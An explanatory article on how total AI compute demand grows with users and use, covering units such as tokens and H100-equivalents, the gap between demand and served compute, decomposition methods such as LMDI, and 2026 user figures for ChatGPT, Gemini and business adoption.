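# How total AI compute demand grows with users and use

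## What counts as demand for AI compute?

Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips, housed in large data centres, that run AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A company needs compute to build an AI model, and more every time somebody uses it. Demand for AI compute is the amount of computation that all this use would take at current prices. It rises when more people and firms take up AI, when each of them uses it more, and when each use takes more computation.

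Forecasters care about the total because companies have to buy compute long before they use it. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, has committed to roughly $800 billion worth, under contracts that run as late as 2036. Nobody can judge whether that is too much or too little without estimating how much computation users will want. The total also matters for safety because it affects how often things can go wrong. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will occur about a thousand times a day in a service used a billion times a day. The stock of chips also limits how many copies of a model can work at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), treats the number of copies as a key quantity for governance. He cites an estimate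 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it.

### Building a model and running it

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers refine it with feedback on its answers and with practice problems. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, such as a chat reply or computer code.

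A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference for as long as the model stays in service. If ten times as many people use the model as the developer expected, the training cost stays the same and the inference cost rises roughly tenfold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, or about $800 million a month, against $6 billion of revenue. It estimates that in all of 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. The comparison is loose, since the years differ and Epoch AI had to apportion OpenAI's yearly inference spending by revenue, but it gives an idea of how quickly a recurring cost can overtake a one-off one.

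Those final runs are a small part of what it takes to develop a model. Developers first make many smaller runs to test designs and catch problems early. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute in 2024 at around $5 billion, ten times the cost of the final runs, with the rest going to experiments, the production of artificial training data and basic research. Published figures for a model's "training compute" usually leave out most of this work. Epoch AI, for example, uses the term for the final run alone. Experiments do not grow with the number of users, but developers repeat them for each new generation of models.

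Training and inference also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Developers use finished models to write training data for the next ones, and during post-training a model may work through a problem many times so that the developer can reward its best attempts. Ord calls this inference during training. It is physically the same activity as answering a customer, but no customer asked for it, and it would continue if the number of users halved. Estimating how compute grows with users therefore requires separating the computation that rises with use from the computation that does not, whether it is called training or inference.

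Big developers use much of their compute for training, research and their own use of their models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27%, according to Tom's Hardware, which estimates that free access took no more than another $640 million. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude accounted for the remaining $5.93 billion or more. OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Measuring customer use by either company's total stock of chips would therefore overstate it by a factor of two or more.

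### From tokens to watts

Providers measure use in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. A token of English text is about three quarters of a word. A model processes the tokens in the user's request, then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a large amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

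A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and cloud companies commonly rent out chips on that basis. Because chips differ in speed, many analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by that of the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip the company designed itself, has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Data centre companies often state capacity in watts, which measure the rate at which a site draws electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts.

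To see how these units connect, suppose a million people each use 10,000 tokens a day and each token takes 2 trillion FLOP. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and the actual FLOP per token varies a great deal between models. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a maximum power of 700 watts.

1. The million people use 10 billion tokens a day, which takes 2 × 10²² FLOP.
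2. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in practice. At a quarter of it, an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and needs 40 million seconds for the job, or about 11,100 chip-hours.
3. There are 24 hours in a day, so some 460 H100s have to work around the clock.
4. Those chips draw up to about 320 kilowatts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the figure for the whole data centre, to about 650 kilowatts.

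If each person used twice as many tokens, every number after the first million would double, even with no new users. People ask most of their questions during waking hours, so a real service would need more than 460 chips to handle the busiest part of the day.

The last two steps of the conversion also drift over time, because newer chips get more computation out of each watt. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI translates into 103,000 and about 1.7 million H100e. That is roughly 1,900 watts per H100e at the start and 1,100 at the end, though these ratios reflect Epoch AI's own modelling assumptions and are not independent evidence. For the whole world, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives more than 15 million H100e and more than 10 gigawatts in January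 2026, or under 700 watts each. This figure is probably lower because Epoch AI's chip-sales estimates add up the rated power of the chips alone, without the buildings around them. It helps to check whether a gigawatt figure in the news includes the buildings, since this changes the result by a factor of about two.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical computing power, but inference often depends more on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* series in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a prompt for each one, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast that assumed a fixed number of tokens per H100-equivalent would have predicted only 2.6-fold growth in that capacity.

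### Who or what is a user?

Companies report how many people use a service as a number of active users, meaning those who used it at least once in a given period, usually a day, a week or a month. The number depends heavily on the period. If 30 out of 100 people use a chatbot every day, 40 use it once a week and 30 use it once a month, about 37 are active on an average day, 77 in an average week and all 100 in a month. The daily count is barely more than a third of the monthly one. A claim that an app has a billion users is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period. It is even less useful for estimating compute, because someone who asks one question a month can count as much as someone who works with the system all day. Companies also tend to count accounts, so a person who uses two chatbots appears in two companies' totals.

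Much AI use happens without a person typing. Software developers can connect their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Many business customers pay for this by the token, whereas individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the third quarter of 2026, the APIs for Google's own models processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*. About 75 customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, had each used at least 10 trillion tokens over the preceding year. Each of them therefore used at least 27 billion tokens a day on average, as much as 2.7 million of the imaginary people in the example above. Neither one nor 2.7 million is a sensible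 count of users for such a customer.

AI also reaches people inside other products. A search engine that puts a written summary above its results runs a language model for people who may never have opened a chatbot, and whether they count as AI users depends on the definition. The systems that choose which videos and posts people see also run on AI chips, and Epoch AI cites them as one reason Google's and Meta's frontier labs get only part of their parent companies' compute.

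AI companies' own use of AI is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that this value passed the company's monthly spending on staff in April, excluding share-based pay. Customer prices overstate the compute involved, since Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. The internal work is still use, because staff give Claude tasks and get results back, and it grows when they give it more. It appears in the accounts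 under research and development and is missing from a count of customers.

### Demand, served compute and capacity

If a restaurant fills all forty of its seats every evening, its capacity is forty seats, and it has a record of the meals it serves. Demand also includes everyone who saw the queue and went home, but the restaurant has no record of them.

People regularly confuse three quantities of AI compute. Installed capacity is the computation that chips in working data centres could perform. Served compute is the computation that providers perform for users. Demand is the computation needed for everything users would do at current prices, whether or not providers serve it. When chips are plentiful, served compute equals demand and some capacity is idle. When chips are short, served compute cannot exceed the capacity that providers set aside for users, and demand keeps rising above it.

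Epoch AI estimates capacity from outside, using chip sales, company filings and disclosures of electrical power, and its ranges commonly span a factor of about two. It tries to count chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which still lack a building or a power connection, so its totals are somewhat higher than the capacity that is switched on. Served compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. Providers know it exactly because they meter every token, and they occasionally publish a figure, as Google does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute.

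Demand for AI compute is not measured directly. It includes questions people didn't ask because they had reached their plan's limit, and products firms didn't build because they couldn't get the chips. A provider could count the requests it turns away, but the count would not be an accurate measure of unmet demand, since some people retry several times and others give up. The definition also has to specify a price, because demand depends on it. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At the lower price, more tasks become worth doing, so demand rises even if people's needs stay the same.

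Observers can see that demand exceeds supply. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet all its demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). By November, Amazon's cloud business had largely sold its big blocks of committed capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

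These claims come from sellers, and Jassy had a $220 billion spending plan to justify. Customers who fear a shortage may also reserve more than they need, so a sold-out order book may overstate demand. But the engineers whom InfoQ cites, who had nothing to sell, had trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand at Amazon and other providers. Anthropic's accounts also suggest a shortage. The company's compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that rise must come from better software and models, but the accounts do not show how much. It is reasonable to conclude that demand exceeded served compute throughout 2026, though the size of the gap is unknown.

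A provider that is short of chips can still increase the compute it serves to customers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips from research to customers or back, and served compute can jump in a month when no new chips arrive. It can also buy extra capacity at short notice, at a higher price per unit. Apart from these adjustments, as long as the shortage lasts, a chart of tokens served mostly shows how fast the industry adds chips and how much work it gets out of each one.

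## How can growth be split between more users and more use per user?

A provider that processes seven times as many tokens as a year earlier may have seven times as many users, or the same users may each use seven times as much. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The difference matters for a forecast, since the world has only so many people, while a person who hands work to agents can use far more computation than one who types questions. To separate the two, analysts write total compute as a product:

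total compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

A task here is one thing a user wants done, such as answering a question or fixing a bug. Multiplying users by tasks per user gives total tasks, multiplying that by tokens per task gives total tokens, and multiplying that by compute per token gives total compute. In the earlier example of a million people, each person's 10,000 tokens a day might come from 20 tasks of 500 tokens each.

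The equation is an identity, which means that it is true by definition. No data could refute it. People use AI in very different ways, however, so the product is more informative when analysts work it out for each kind of use and add up the results:

C = Σᵢ Uᵢ × Kᵢ × Tᵢ × Fᵢ

Here C is total compute and i is a kind of use, such as chat or agents. For each kind, Uᵢ is the number of users, Kᵢ is tasks per user, Tᵢ is tokens per task and Fᵢ is compute per token.

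Published estimates of AI's energy use and emissions often use part of this chain. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy that AI inference takes, multiplies users by their daily tasks and by the energy per task. A billion people who each used 1.7 watt-hours a day for occasional chat would draw about 0.07 gigawatts on average. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) covers the last two factors, multiplying 261 tokens by 440 billion FLOP per token to get roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP for one simple query. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) leaves out tasks. It divides its estimate of world use in mid-2024, about a trillion tokens a day, by 8 billion people to get 125 tokens per person per day. Many of those people used no AI, so few were close to that average.

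### Adding up growth

Total compute grows by the product of the growth in each factor. If in one year users grow 1.5-fold, tasks per user 1.2-fold and tokens per task twofold, while compute per token halves, total compute grows 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.8-fold, an increase of 80%. Adding the percentages (50 + 20 + 100 − 50) would wrongly give 120%. Natural logarithms do add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms (0.41 + 0.18 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.59, the logarithm of 1.8). Dividing each logarithm by the total gives that factor's share of the growth. Users account for 69% and tasks per user for 31%, and the other two factors cancel out.

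Energy economists have worked this way for decades. In 1990 the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya wrote carbon dioxide emissions as

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

where GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Kaya's identity is a version of an older one, impact = population × affluence × technology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses it to organise its discussion of what drives emissions. The IPCC's *3.1. Introduction* to that subject starts from an estimate that emissions have grown by about 1.7% a year since the middle of the 19th century. It splits this roughly into 1% for population and 2% for income per person, minus 1% for the falling amount of energy per unit of GDP and 0.3% for the falling amount of carbon per unit of energy.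 For 1970 to 2004, IPCC (2007) gives 1.9% a year, made up of 1.6% for population, 1.8% for income per person, −1.2% for energy per unit of GDP and −0.2% for carbon per unit of energy. (The parts add up to 2.0% because of rounding.)

Compute demand can be split in much the same way. Users take the place of population, tasks per user take the place of income per person, and the last two factors describe how much of a resource each unit of activity uses. The IPCC can simply add growth rates because, for changes of 1 or 2% a year, the percentage change nearly equals the change in the logarithm. But AI use can grow by several hundred per cent in a year, and then only multiplying growth factors or adding logarithms gives the right total.

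### An invented example

Consider a world with two kinds of AI user. All the numbers are invented.

| Group and year | Users | Tokens per user per day | Total tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, year 0 | 500 million | 5,000 | 2.5 trillion |
| Agents, year 0 | 5 million | 2 million | 10 trillion |
| Chat, year 1 | 750 million | 6,000 | 4.5 trillion |
| Agents, year 1 | 20 million | 4 million | 80 trillion |

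Total use grows from 12.5 trillion to 84.5 trillion tokens a day, or 6.76-fold. One way to split the growth goes as follows.

1. The number of users rises from 505 million to 770 million, which is 1.52-fold.
2. Suppose the mix had stayed as it was in year 0, with 99% of users on chat and 1% on agents, while each group moved to its year-1 level of use. Average use would have risen from 24,752 tokens a day to 45,545, or 1.84-fold.
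3. The mix did change, and agent users went from 1.0% of all users to 2.6%. This lifts the average from 45,545 to 109,740, a further 2.41-fold. Energy economists call it the mix effect or structure effect.

Apart from rounding, 1.52 × 1.84 × 2.41 = 6.76. On a logarithmic scale, the number of users accounts for 22% of the growth, use per user at the old mix for 32%, and the mix effect for 46%.

Average use per user grew 4.43-fold, although chat users used only 1.2 times as many tokens as before and agent users twice as many. The average rose faster than use in either group because an agent user consumed 400 times as much as a chat user in year 0, so a small increase in the share of users who used agents raised the average a lot. The largest single change was that 15 million more people began to use agents.

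The median user, the one in the middle when users are ranked by use, is an even worse guide. More than 97% of users are chat users in both years, so the median goes from 5,000 tokens to 6,000. Multiplying it by the number of users would give 4.6 trillion tokens in year 1, about a twentieth of the true total, and growth of 1.83-fold instead of 6.76-fold. The identity works only with the mean. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) applies the same reasoning to organisations estimating their own AI energy use. Its model draws each prompt's energy from a distribution across individual users, so heavy users enter the total in proportion to what they consume.

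Estimates by researchers at Microsoft show a mix effect of similar size. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated the energy of queries to large models from measured chip speeds and assumed answer lengths. They estimate that serving a billion ordinary queries a day, with a median answer of 300 tokens, takes 0.7 gigawatt-hours. If a tenth of the queries are long ones, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The number of queries and the energy for each kind of query stay the same, so the whole 2.4-fold increase is a mix effect. On these figures the long tenth would use over 60% of the energy. The median ordinary query takes 0.31 watt-hours, which is less than the mean, and a billion queries at that median would take only 0.31 gigawatt-hours. Part of the gap between this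 and the 0.7 gigawatt-hour estimate is a 31% allowance for idle machines and networking, and most of the rest comes from the minority of queries that use far more than the median.

To convert the example from tokens to compute, suppose that every token took the same amount of computation in year 0 and that better chips and software halve this amount by year 1. Compute then grows 3.38-fold, half as much as tokens. The multipliers for users, use per user and the mix effect stay at 1.52, 1.84 and 2.41, and compute per token adds a multiplier of 0.5. Users now account for 35% of the growth instead of 22%, use per user for 50%, the mix effect for 72% and compute per token for −57%. The users' share has risen only because total growth is smaller. Multipliers are therefore safer to quote than shares, especially when some factors fall.

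The effect of reducing compute per token also depends on which product improves. If compute per token halved for agents alone, total compute would grow 3.56-fold, almost as little as if it halved for everyone. If it halved for chat alone, total compute would still grow 6.58-fold, so an efficiency gain in the most popular product can have almost no effect on the total.

### The order of substitution

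The example changed use per user first and the mix second, but the order could reasonably be reversed. With the year-1 mix and year-0 levels of use, average use rises to 56,818 tokens, so the mix effect is 2.30 and the use-per-user effect is 1.93. The product is the same, and neither order is more correct. The split differs because 1% of users double their heavy agent use in the first version, while 2.6% do in the second.

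Economists met this problem before computers, when splitting a rise in spending into higher prices and larger quantities. De Boer and Rodrigues trace the history in *Decomposition analysis* (2019). Étienne Laspeyres, in 1871, weighted price changes by what people bought at the start of the period, and Hermann Paasche, in 1874, by what they bought at the end. Irving Fisher proposed the geometric mean of the two in 1922. For the invented example, Fisher's method gives 1.89 for use per user and 2.35 for the mix. Four factors allow 24 possible orders and five allow 120, and analysts sometimes compute every one and average the results.

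The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) avoids the choice of order. Index decomposition of this kind entered energy research in the early 1980s, in studies of industrial electricity use, according to Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*. Gale Boyd and colleagues brought in the Divisia approach in 1987. It treats every factor as changing smoothly through time and adds up the small contributions along the way. Since statistics usually cover only the start and end of a period, analysts have to approximate the path between them, and the early approximations left part of the change unexplained. B. W. Ang and co-authors removed this remainder in the late 1990s by using the logarithmic mean, which for two different positive numbers a and b is

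L(a, b) = (a − b) / ln(a / b)

The contribution of a factor X to the change in total compute is then

ΔC(X) = Σᵢ L(Cᵢ in year 1, Cᵢ in year 0) × ln(Xᵢ in year 1 / Xᵢ in year 0)

where Cᵢ is the compute that goes to kind of use i. The formula leaves nothing over, for a simple reason. By definition, the logarithmic mean of a group's old and new compute, times the logarithm of the group's growth, equals the change in the group's compute. The logarithm of the group's growth is in turn the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Each factor can therefore take its own term, and the terms add up to the total exactly.

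In the example, the logarithmic mean of daily tokens is 70 / ln 8 = 33.7 trillion for agents and 2 / ln 1.8 = 3.4 trillion for chat. Multiplying the sum of these by ln 1.52 gives 15.6 trillion extra tokens a day from growth in users. Growth in use per user adds 33.7 × ln 2 + 3.4 × ln 1.2 = 24.0 trillion, and the change in mix adds the remaining 32.4 trillion of the 72 trillion increase. Dividing each amount by 37.7 trillion, the logarithmic mean of the two overall totals, and taking the exponential gives multipliers of 1.51 for users, 1.89 for use per user and 2.36 for the mix.

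The multiplier for users is slightly off, since the number of users rose 1.52-fold. De Boer and Rodrigues explain that the weights in this version, called LMDI-I, add up to a little less than one. A second version, LMDI-II, rescales the weights and gives 1.52, 1.89 and 2.35. Unlike LMDI-II, however, LMDI-I lets an analyst decompose each company or country separately, combine the results and get the same answer as from a single calculation.

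LMDI has nonetheless become the usual choice. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) cites a comparison by Ang that found it preferable to the other available methods. The International Energy Agency uses it to estimate savings from energy efficiency, according to Silva and Michaelis's *An introduction to decomposition analysis* (2019). However, *Putting decomposition of energy use and pollution on a firm footing*, a working paper from the University of Gothenburg, argues that an unexplained remainder is natural and that its absence is no reason to prefer a method. The argument has some force, since the absence of a remainder shows only that the analyst has divided the whole change among the factors.

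Roux and Plank (2022), in *The misinterpretation of structure effects of the LMDI*, raise a more practical objection, that LMDI-I can find a mix effect where there is none. They invented an economy with three sectors that use the same energy per unit of output. One sector grows 90-fold and the other two grow fivefold. A shift between equally energy-intensive sectors can't affect energy use, so the mix effect should be zero, but LMDI-I puts it at 11% of the increase. This happens because the method measures the mix by each sector's share of output, and these shares depend on total output as well as on the shift between sectors. Roux and Plank propose defining the mix effect by how far each sector lies above or below the average. In the AI example, their method assigns 28.6 trillion of the 72 trillion extra tokens to the mix, compared with 32.4 trillion under LMDI-I, and assigns 17.8 trillion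 to users and 25.6 trillion to use per user. The mix effect is the largest part under all the methods. The split in the numbered list also passes Roux and Plank's test, because if both groups used the same number of tokens per user, the average would not depend on the mix.

### Who belongs in which group

The choice of groups affects the result far more than the choice of formula. Suppose the 5 million agent users in year 0 were 4 million light users, at 1 million tokens a day each, and 1 million heavy users, at 6 million. In year 1 there are 10 million light users, still at 1 million tokens, and 10 million heavy users at 7 million. The totals are the same as before, but with three groups instead of two, use per user at the old mix grows only 1.12-fold and the mix effect rises to 3.96. Most of the apparent doubling in use per agent user comes from a shift towards heavy users.

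| Method | Users | Use per user within groups | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1.52 | 4.43 | none |
| Two groups, use per user first | 1.52 | 1.84 | 2.41 |
| Two groups, mix first | 1.52 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| Two groups, Fisher | 1.52 | 1.89 | 2.35 |
| Two groups, LMDI-I | 1.51 | 1.89 | 2.36 |
| Two groups, LMDI-II | 1.52 | 1.89 | 2.35 |
| Three groups, use per user first | 1.52 | 1.12 | 3.96 |

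Users can always be split into finer groups. If the groups are fine enough, a change in almost anyone's habits counts as a move from one group to another, and growth in use per user shows up as a change in the mix of groups. A sensible grouping reflects differences that matter to the question and can be measured. Emissions researchers face the same trade-off. The IPCC notes that emissions per person in the richest countries approach several hundred times those in the poorest, so global averages can mislead. Its scenario models divide the world into 9 to 15 regions, which keeps the most important differences without requiring unavailable data.

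A group's average can also hide the difference between old and new users. In the example, chat use rises from 5,000 to 6,000 tokens per person. If the 250 million newcomers use only 2,000 tokens each, the original 500 million now average 8,000. Their use has grown 1.6-fold, but the newcomers lower the increase in the average to 1.2-fold. Measuring this difference requires data that follow the same people over time, not just a count of active users.

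The mix effect also makes "more users" an ambiguous answer. Total headcount grew 1.52-fold, but most of the new users were chat users, who barely affect total use. If chat had gained nobody, the world would use 83 trillion tokens in year 1 instead of 84.5 trillion. If agents had gained nobody, it would use 24.5 trillion. When each group's headcount is weighted by its use per person, the number of users grew 3.5-fold at the old levels of use and 3.7-fold at the new ones. The same data can therefore support saying that users explain a 1.52-fold increase or a 3.5-fold one. Which is more helpful depends on where the 15 million new agent users came from. It is natural to say that people are using AI more if these users already used chat, and that more people are using AI if they are newcomers. The table doesn't show how many of them already used chat.

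The LMDI formula also has trouble with new kinds of use. If nobody had used agents in year 0, the formula would divide by zero inside a logarithm. The usual remedy, which De Boer and Rodrigues mention, is to replace the zero with a tiny positive number. Nearly all the compute of the new use then ends up in the mix effect. That is a fair description of what happened, but the analyst learns little beyond the fact that a new product arrived.

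### What an identity cannot show

A decomposition divides growth among factors but doesn't show that any of them caused it. The IPCC's *2.4. Analysis of Literature* makes this point about the Kaya identity, and adds that the factors depend on each other in many emissions scenarios. For example, scenario builders often assume that fast economic growth makes firms replace their equipment sooner, and that newer equipment uses less energy. *The global Kaya identity* (2014) gives a similar case. If income per person rises by 1% and the other factors stay the same, emissions rise by 1%. But if energy use per unit of GDP falls as people get richer, emissions rise by less.

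For AI, the most important link is probably that reducing compute per token increases use, because cheaper tokens make longer tasks and new kinds of work worthwhile. Litowitz and colleagues compare this with Britain's coal consumption, which rose sharply after James Watt's more efficient steam engine made coal worth using in more industries. They argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models had the same effect on AI in 2025, opening up uses such as bulk document processing that had been too expensive.

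The invented example shows how badly a decomposition can mislead when this happens. Compute per token halved, which looks like a 50% saving, but the true saving was only 5% if agent users doubled their consumption solely because tokens had become cheaper. Without the efficiency gain, they would have stayed at 2 million tokens a day, and total use would have been 44.5 trillion tokens. With the gain, total use was 84.5 trillion tokens at half the compute, equivalent to 42.25 trillion tokens at the old compute per token. If the lower price had also attracted half of the 20 million agent users, total use without the gain would have been only 24.5 trillion tokens, and the gain would have raised total compute by 72%. The four multipliers are the same in all these cases. Choosing between them requires evidence on how users respond to price, which a decomposition doesn't contain.

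A link between growth in users and growth in use per user also affects forecasts that project the two separately. Suppose a forecaster expects users to grow 1.2- to 2-fold and use per user to grow 2- to 6-fold. Multiplying the two low values and the two high values gives total growth of 2.4- to 12-fold. But if new users tend to be light users, fast growth in users goes with slow growth in use per user, and a range of 4-fold (2 × 2) to 7.2-fold (1.2 × 6) is more realistic. If falling prices raise both, totals near 2.4-fold or 12-fold become more likely.

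The total can also determine the factors. In a shortage like that of 2026, a provider that gains a million users may tighten its usage limits or switch people to a smaller model. The identity would then show rapid growth in users offset by a fall in use per user or compute per token, although the number of chips had fixed total served compute from the start.

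## How many users are there, and how much further can the number grow?

ChatGPT has one of the longest public records of user numbers among AI chatbots. OpenAI has reported its weekly active users at irregular intervals since 2023, and *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the figures. The table shows figures from about a year apart.

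| Date | Weekly users | Growth rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| October 2024 | 250 million | 2.7-fold a year |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 3.2-fold a year |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.5-fold a year |

Growth sped up until late 2025 and then slowed sharply. ChatGPT passed 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025. It gained 550 million in the year to October 2025 and 400 million in the year after.

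The slowdown was uneven. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and took another six months to pass a billion, a growth rate of only about 1.2-fold a year. It reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which attributes the delay to users' dislike of the GPT-5 model and to stronger competitors. It then gained 200 million more in about two months, as IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported from an interview with Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. OpenAI had removed the message limits on free users' ordinary text chats in August, and students went back to school in September, but it is hard to tell from outside how much either contributed. On 2 December OpenAI was still reporting more than 1.2 billion, so the faster growth may already have ended.

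OpenAI's paying users have grown faster than its total weekly users. In February 2026 it had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, and by December the two groups together exceeded 100 million. Paying users therefore rose about 1.7-fold in ten months, while total weekly users rose about 1.3-fold.

Growth in Google's Gemini app has slowed similarly. The app had 350 million monthly users in March 2025 and 650 million in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025). That is a rate of nearly threefold a year, and Google attributed part of the rise to a popular image generator. By July 2026 the app had 950 million monthly users. In October, Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported that it had reached a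 billion, about 1.5 times the figure of a year earlier.

Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion people a month used Meta AI, the assistant built into its other apps. The search service Perplexity had more than 100 million monthly users in April 2026, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Chinese services such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao add many more users, few of whom are likely to use ChatGPT, since OpenAI does not offer it in mainland China.

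### What the counts measure

OpenAI passed one billion users by three different measures in 2026. In May, ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users. In July, CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that its models had reached more than a billion active users, a count that includes users of other companies' products built on those models. In August, ChatGPT itself passed a billion weekly users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Because the measures differ, the repeated figure does not show that growth stopped between May and August.

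Gemini has a billion monthly users and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so the two counts are not directly comparable. OpenAI said in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. This is OpenAI's own comparison with its competitors, but even a threefold gap would make the user counts a poor guide to relative use.

The services also share users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion, and Gemini and Meta AI have a billion each. If nobody used more than one of them, the three would reach 3.2 billion different people. If every Gemini and Meta AI user also used ChatGPT, they would reach only about 1.2 billion. The true number is probably nearer 1.2 billion, because PYMNTS's research found that 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT at least once, though trying it doesn't mean using it every week. Companies may also count people with separate work and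 home accounts twice, which would lower the number further.

Companies choose which user figures to publish and when, and they often announce round numbers as "more than" some threshold, so growth rates over a few months are rough. IT之家's list has no new weekly figure for ChatGPT between February and late August 2026, the slowest stretch in the record. What companies count can also change between announcements. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman compared 2 million weekly developers in 2023 with 4 million developers who "have built with OpenAI", according to programmer Simon Willison's live notes (Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). The later number includes people who tried building with OpenAI once and left, so the number of weekly developers may have grown much less than twofold.

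### How many firms use AI?

Government surveys avoid some of these problems, because a statistical office can ask the same question of a representative sample of firms. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. But the Bureau has changed its question about AI twice. Until the first change, in November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which includes accounting, sales and customer service. The new wording nearly doubled measured adoption, to 18%, according to *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article by Ramp, which sells payment software to businesses.

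Growth rates are therefore meaningful only while the survey wording stays the same. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg finds that adoption in the old series rose by 1.2 percentage points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards. He estimated the turning point from the data, so its date is tentative. In the new series, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives in full, adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a rate of about 8 points, or 1.5-fold, a year. It rose 2.5 points in the first five months and 4.8 points in the next five and a half, so adoption among firms was speeding up while the growth of ChatGPT and Gemini was slowing.

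In October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The new wording may have confused people, but the data don't prove it. Two weeks later the yes share was 25.0%, so the earlier drop may not have meant that adoption had peaked.

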